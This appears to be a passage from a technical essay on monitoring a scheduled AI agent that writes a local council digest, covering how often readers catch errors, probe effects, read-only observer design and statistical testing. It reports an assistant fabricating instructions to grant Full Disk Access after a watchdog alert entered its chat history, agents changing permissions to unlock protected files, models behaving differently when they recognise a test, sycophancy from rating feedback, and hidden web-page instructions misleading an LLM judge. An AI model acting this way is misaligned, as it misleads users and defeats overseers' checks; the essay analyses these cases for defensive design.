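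The 95% figure for 300 subscribers is reasonable for an error that any reader could notice, such as a digest full of last week's news. It is far too high for an invented council vote. If only two subscribers attended the meeting, both read the item and each has a 10% chance of reporting the error, the operator has only a 19% chance of hearing about it from them, and the other 298 subscribers add little to that chance.

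Readers have more chances to notice a fault that lasts, but they can still take a long time to do so. Suppose a digest has one attentive reader, who opens one issue in seven at random and notices the fault in half of the issues they open. The chance of discovery is then 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 per issue, so discovery takes 14 issues on average, or two weeks for a daily digest, and has about a 10% chance of taking more than 31 issues. A reader who opens only the Sunday issue, every week, would find the fault slightly sooner, after 11 issues on average, if it is equally likely to begin on any day.

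Both averages are calculated as if the reader had a fresh 50% chance of noticing the fault each time. That may be realistic for a small, easily overlooked defect such as a wrong date. But "notices half the errors" could also mean that the reader recognises half of all kinds of error at once and never recognises the rest. The reader might then notice a stale digest on first opening it but never notice an invented vote, however many issues contained one.

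### Asking people to check an item

Maier's survey found errors in 1,220 stories, while only 130 people had reported errors unprompted. By that comparison, asking people revealed more than nine times as many faulty stories as waiting for reports. Some of the difference must come from errors too small to be worth reporting, but the method would suit a local digest. Each week, the operator could pick a published item at random, send it to someone named in it, and ask whether anything is wrong or missing.

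Not everyone will answer. In the surveys that Porlezza and colleagues compare, 68% of the American sources replied after several reminders, but only 50% of the Swiss and 15% of the Italian ones did. If half of the people the digest's operator asks reply, there will be about 26 answers a year. If those people recognise every error in the item, the operator has about a 74% chance of finding at least one error in a year when 5% of items contain one, and a 23% chance when 1% do. Weekly questions are therefore too slow to serve as an alarm, but over time they give a rough idea of how often the digest is wrong, which complaints can't provide.

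The people named in an item can also say what it leaves out. In both countries, the most common complaint about stories that were technically correct but misleading was that they lacked essential information. Sources reported this in 28% of the American stories and 35% of the Swiss ones. A councillor who was at the meeting could likewise report a decision that none of the agent's sources mentioned.

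## Keeping observers read-only

If an operator passes complaints, clicks and detector verdicts to the agent so that it can improve, the observer no longer shows how the agent behaves on its own. An observer that changes the agent can also cause new failures. In the OpenClaw assistant that Wu operates, monitoring tools duplicated an entry in the schedule, gave a model the material for false instructions and put test results into the automated reader's records.

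### The probe effect

A *probe effect* is a change in a system caused by measuring it. Early work on the effect dealt with concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, worried that a debugger might hide the synchronization errors it was supposed to reveal.

Suppose two processes each add one to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A debugger that slows one process may delay its reading until the other has written 6. The counter then reaches 7 as it should, and the error returns when the programmer removes the debugger. Gait planted synchronization errors in example programs and did not find that this effect prevented the debugger from locating them. *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986), a paper about the effect, followed a year later.

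Removing probes can also disrupt software with strict deadlines. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), it changes how the software uses the processor's fast memory, and tasks that used to meet their deadlines may then miss them. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* argues that both the amount of overhead a tracing tool adds and how evenly the tool spreads it matter. Presumably, a delay that affects every process equally is less likely to change their order.

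Most scheduled agents work one step at a time, so small delays matter less to them, although a slow observer could still push a job past its time limit. An observer can also affect an LLM agent in a way it can't affect ordinary programs. The model responds to whatever text is in its context, so a sentence from an observer can change what it writes.

| How an observer can change an agent | Evidence |
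|---|---|
| Writing to its files or schedule | Documented in Wu's system |
| Placing alerts in its context | Documented in Wu's system |
| Adding instructions during a run | Documented in an experiment, where it was intentional |
| Using up its quota | Inferred, because the documented case involved other jobs |
| Feeding verdicts back to it | Inferred |
| Feeding audience figures back to it | Inferred from the training of a chat model |

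### An audit that edited the schedule

In the first documented case, the operators left the new daily analysis job out of the cron schedule and responded by building what Wu calls a convergence engine. It compares a written list of the jobs, services and model providers that should be running with what the computer is set to run. For each kind of item, the engine was supposed to start with alerts only, then preview its corrections, and apply them automatically only after a week without differences.

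The daily audit, however, ran the engine in a mode that applied corrections. Three times, a fault in the comparison led it to add a duplicate entry to the cron schedule. Wu attributes this to a job listed by its bare name, a mismatch in format, and an audit with permission to make changes. In a hypothetical example, a job appears as `digest.sh` in the list and `/jobs/digest.sh` in the schedule. A program that compares the two as plain text treats the job as missing and adds it. If someone deletes the extra line without fixing the comparison, a later audit can add another.

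Wu counts three incidents, but they seem to be one fault that recurred. If the duplicated job had been the council digest, residents would have received it twice. With a read-only audit, the same fault would have produced a false message that the digest was missing from the schedule, which the operator could have disproved by checking the schedule.

The operators forced the audit into preview mode and adopted a rule that audits never change anything. They kept the engine, and Wu credits it with removing the manual step that someone had forgotten. Software can therefore still repair a schedule, as long as an inspection doesn't trigger the repair.

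### An alert that entered the conversation

In the second case, a watchdog program sent the user a system alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert and told the user to grant Full Disk Access to a cron program in the Mac's settings.

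The user hadn't asked about this, and the instructions had no basis in the situation. They could have done harm by opening protected files to that program. The watchdog had done its job by reporting a problem. The fault was in how the system stored the report, because the history showed the assistant itself raising the alert and the model continued from there.

Weeks later, the investigation of the failed backups found that missing Full Disk Access was causing a real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still rightly classes the instructions as a fabrication, because the model had no grounds for them at the time.

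Each program that sends alerts now tags them, and a proxy between the chat and the model removes tagged messages before it shortens the history to fit the model's limit. The order probably matters, because if the proxy shortened the history first, alerts could push out real messages, or the cut could remove a tag and leave the rest of the alert. The repair still depends on the author of every new alert remembering the tag, which is the same kind of manual step that left the analysis job out of the schedule. Alerts that go to a separate channel need no tag.

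### Previews and tests in the observer's records

An observer can also corrupt its own evidence. The job that contains Wu's automated reader has a preview mode that shows operators what it would report. But preview runs saved their scores and status to the same place as real runs until the operators audited the code. Wu doesn't say how many previews this affected.

The job's test suite did more damage. It ran on the production computer without its own home folder, so it wrote to the live score history. The tests added a made-up failure about three times a day for roughly two months, for a total of around 180 false rows. The job normally adds one row a day, so the false rows would have outnumbered the real ones by three to one.

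The false rows all carried a fixed date from the test data, which made them easy to recognise. A preview run would carry the current date and look like a real second run, so it would be harder to find and remove. The operators found the test results in July, when they collected the data to decide whether the reader should go live. They blocked the path in both the tests and the program, and the analysis rules excluded any false rows that remained. None remained when Wu applied the rules.

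Neither fault changed the agent, so an observer can be read-only and still keep unreliable records. If the operators had missed the test results, the reader's history would have shown a long series of failures that never happened.

### The agent that silenced itself

An agent can also affect its observers or its own delivery by changing something they depend on. For example, the 13-hour silence in Wu's system began when the agent saved a completion note in a reserved file and the gateway then stripped all the content from its replies. The agent wrote the note after a task in which it was handling an alert, so monitoring may have contributed too.

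A monitor that checked whether the model had answered would have found an answer to every message. Only a check at the user's end, for example in WhatsApp, would have shown that no answer had arrived. According to Wu, the proxy that now guards reserved files replaces whatever the agent tries to write to them with comments, so the special behaviour stays off.

The same accident could disable an observer. If the missed-run alert for the council digest reads its grace period from a settings file in the agent's folder, an agent told to tidy that folder might delete or rewrite the file and unintentionally stop the alert from working.

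### Quotas, verdicts and clicks

An observer that uses the same model account as the agent draws on the same quota of calls. In Wu's record, daytime jobs used up a backup provider's free quota and the evening digest failed. Those jobs weren't observers, but an observer could easily do the same. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made an average of 6.4 calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps. If each step needs one call, a quota of 174 calls covers 15 unmonitored runs but only 10 monitored ones. Giving the observer a separate account with its own spending limit prevents this.

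Verdicts can reach an agent through shared code even if nobody sends them. Three of the five signals in Wu's reader use the same modules as the prompts for the jobs it checks. For example, one signal searches for the same past phrases that the strictest prompts forbid. Wu shares the code to keep the prompts and signals consistent. But a model can obey the prompt by making the same false claim in other words, which the signal then misses. This may be one reason the reader raised no alerts when it went live, although this hasn't been tested. An operator could keep a few detection rules out of the prompts and see whether they fire more often than the shared ones.

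Audience figures are riskier because they measure interest, not accuracy. OpenAI's early assessment was that training on user ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Audience figures in a scheduled agent's prompt can have a similar effect without any training. If the prompt includes 90 clicks for "Library to close", 12 for "Library decision postponed", and an instruction to choose items that people will open, the next digest may well contain more closures. This risk is an inference, as no documented case in a scheduled digest has come up.

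Observers can also distort these figures. If a link checker opens the digest's six links at 09:15, an alarm for days without clicks can't fire, even if the digest reached nobody. The checker should test the destination pages directly or identify itself so the counter can ignore it.

### A read-only design

Wu describes the automated reader as read-only by construction and bound by the rule that audits never change anything. Rules help, but only an observer's credentials can guarantee that it makes no changes. One way to divide the permissions for the council digest would be:

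| Account | Agent's files | Published digest | Verdict store | Operator's alert channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read and write | Submit a draft | No access | No access |
| Observer | Read a copy | Read | Add entries | Send |
| Publisher | No access | Publish, hold or replace | Read | Send |
| Operator | Full access | Full access | Read | Receive |

The accounts have to be separate at the operating system or service level. File permissions inside the agent's own account are a weak barrier, because some agents change permissions that get in their way. Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked permission changes in their tests. When they allowed them on tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking the file was right in those tasks but would be wrong for a verdict store.

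The observer should fetch the digest from the public page or the Telegram channel, save a timestamped copy, and inspect that copy. It then checks what residents see, and a fault in the observer can only damage the copy. An LLM judge can return a verdict without tools. If it has none, an instruction hidden in a web page that the digest quotes may still mislead the judge but can't make it edit or send anything.

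Verdicts belong in a store that the agent can't read, and previews and tests need stores of their own. The simplest safeguard is for the program to have no default location, as in this line of Python:

```
store = os.environ["VERDICT_STORE"]
```

If nobody has set a location, the program stops with an error instead of writing to the live history. Only the account that runs the live observer should have permission to write there, so that a test set to the wrong location also fails visibly.

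Alerts should take a route that the agent can't read or switch off and that doesn't pass through its gateway, such as a text message to the operator's phone. Wu's record describes a nine-hour gateway outage in which, besides the problem with the quiet-hours filter, one program logged a warning without alerting anyone and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu concluded that alerts about a gateway failure must use a channel that still works when the gateway is down.

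Running the observer on a separate computer protects it from failures of the agent's whole machine. Wu notes that when the observer and its watchdog share a single machine, both stop when it sleeps. But a second machine needs its own updates, passwords and monitoring, and Wu built the reader into an existing job to avoid adding parts that could fail. For a small operator, a reasonable compromise is to run the missed-run alert and the check of the public page elsewhere, since neither needs private data, and to read traces on the agent's computer under another account.

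### Testing the agent with the observer off

*Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) says that a probe should not change the target's behaviour or state. Researchers can prove this for some formal models. *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (2017) sets out to prove it for an observer that only receives reports and never forces the system to send any, though the researchers still had to add code to the system to send them. Nobody can prove it for an operator's scripts, prompts and accounts, so the operator has to test it.

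The smallest test runs the agent once with the observer on and once with it off. One run of each is enough because ordinary code assembles the prompt, the context and the list of tools before the model gives its first answer. The operator can start both copies of the agent from the same snapshot, with the same saved web pages and a fixed clock. The first requests to the model should be identical, as should the schedules and the agent's files. Any difference comes from the observer or from a source of variation that the operator has not yet controlled. This test would expose an alert in the context or a duplicate cron entry, provided the observer had already run and raised an alert.

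It won't expose effects on quotas or timing, or anything that happens later in the run. For those the operator has to compare finished digests, which differ from run to run even if nothing has changed. Let *p*₁ be the share of faulty digests with the observer off and *p*₂ the share with it on. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

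*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The third row uses the fabrication rates that Kaynar and colleagues measured without and with their monitor, and the others are invented.

| Faulty with observer off | Faulty with observer on | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 17.3% | 10.8% | 445 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

An operator who switched the observer on and off on alternate days would need well over two years to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Anything the observer writes on a day it is on may also affect the next day's run, when it is off. It is better to run copies of the agent on saved pages from many different days without publishing the results.

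A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. If 3 of 30 digests are faulty in each condition, the true rates could still differ by about 15 percentage points either way. Showing that two rates near 10% are within 5 points of each other takes about 620 runs per condition.

Measurements that vary less need fewer runs. If the number of items in a digest has a standard deviation of 1.5, 36 runs in each condition are enough to detect a change of one item in the average. Length, cost, number of tool calls and time taken can also be compared with relatively few runs, and a change in any of them is a reason to look for the cause. Similar results on these measurements don't mean that the digests are equally accurate.

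Research published in 2025 found that some models can often recognise a test, and that models sometimes behave differently when they do. Both copies should therefore receive the usual prompt and realistic pages, and nothing in their context should indicate a trial or an observer.

### When a monitor is allowed to intervene

If an agent publishes an invented vote, a read-only observer can only report it. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested broke the read-only rule and did better, because its instructions to the agents reduced fabrication and led to more correct answers. It would be hard to justify letting 300 residents read a false item just to avoid affecting a measurement.

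But intervention has drawbacks that the lower rate doesn't show. The monitor rejected some correct answers because it misidentified which total a task required. Intervention also makes its own benefit hard to see in daily use. Kaynar and colleagues knew that fabrication had fallen because they had run the same tasks without the monitor. An operator who keeps only the revised digests can't tell whether the monitor is masking a decline in the agent's output.

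Detection and correction can instead be separate steps, each with its own permissions. In the council example, the agent submits a draft, and the observer inspects a copy and records a verdict. The publisher reads the verdict and can do only what the operator has authorised in advance, such as holding the draft or asking once for a revision. The publisher also saves the first draft, the reason for the change and the final text. Because the observer never writes to the agent, the first drafts still show how the agent performs without correction, as long as the revision request stays out of the context for the next day's run.

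This arrangement probably loses part of the monitor's benefit. Much of the monitor's work was giving advice during the run, for instance to stop repeating a call that could never succeed, and a check on the finished draft comes too late for that. The check may still catch invented figures, because code can compare the draft with the tool outputs in the trace.

The delay depends on who corrects the draft. If a check and one revision take eight model calls of five seconds each, the digest is 40 seconds late, which no resident will notice. But if the operator needs two hours to review each edition that the detector flags, a detector with 18 false alarms a year will delay 18 good editions from 09:00 to 11:00.

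The operator could start the agent at 07:00 to leave time for a review before nine. The digest would then leave out anything that appeared in the two hours before publication, which hardly matters for last night's council meeting but would matter for a flood warning. The operator must also decide in advance what the publisher should do when nobody reviews a draft in time. For a council digest, it can post a notice of the delay and keep the draft on hold. For flood warnings, waiting may be more dangerous than a mistake, so the publisher could send the official warning unchanged, with a link to its source, and hold only the text that the model wrote.
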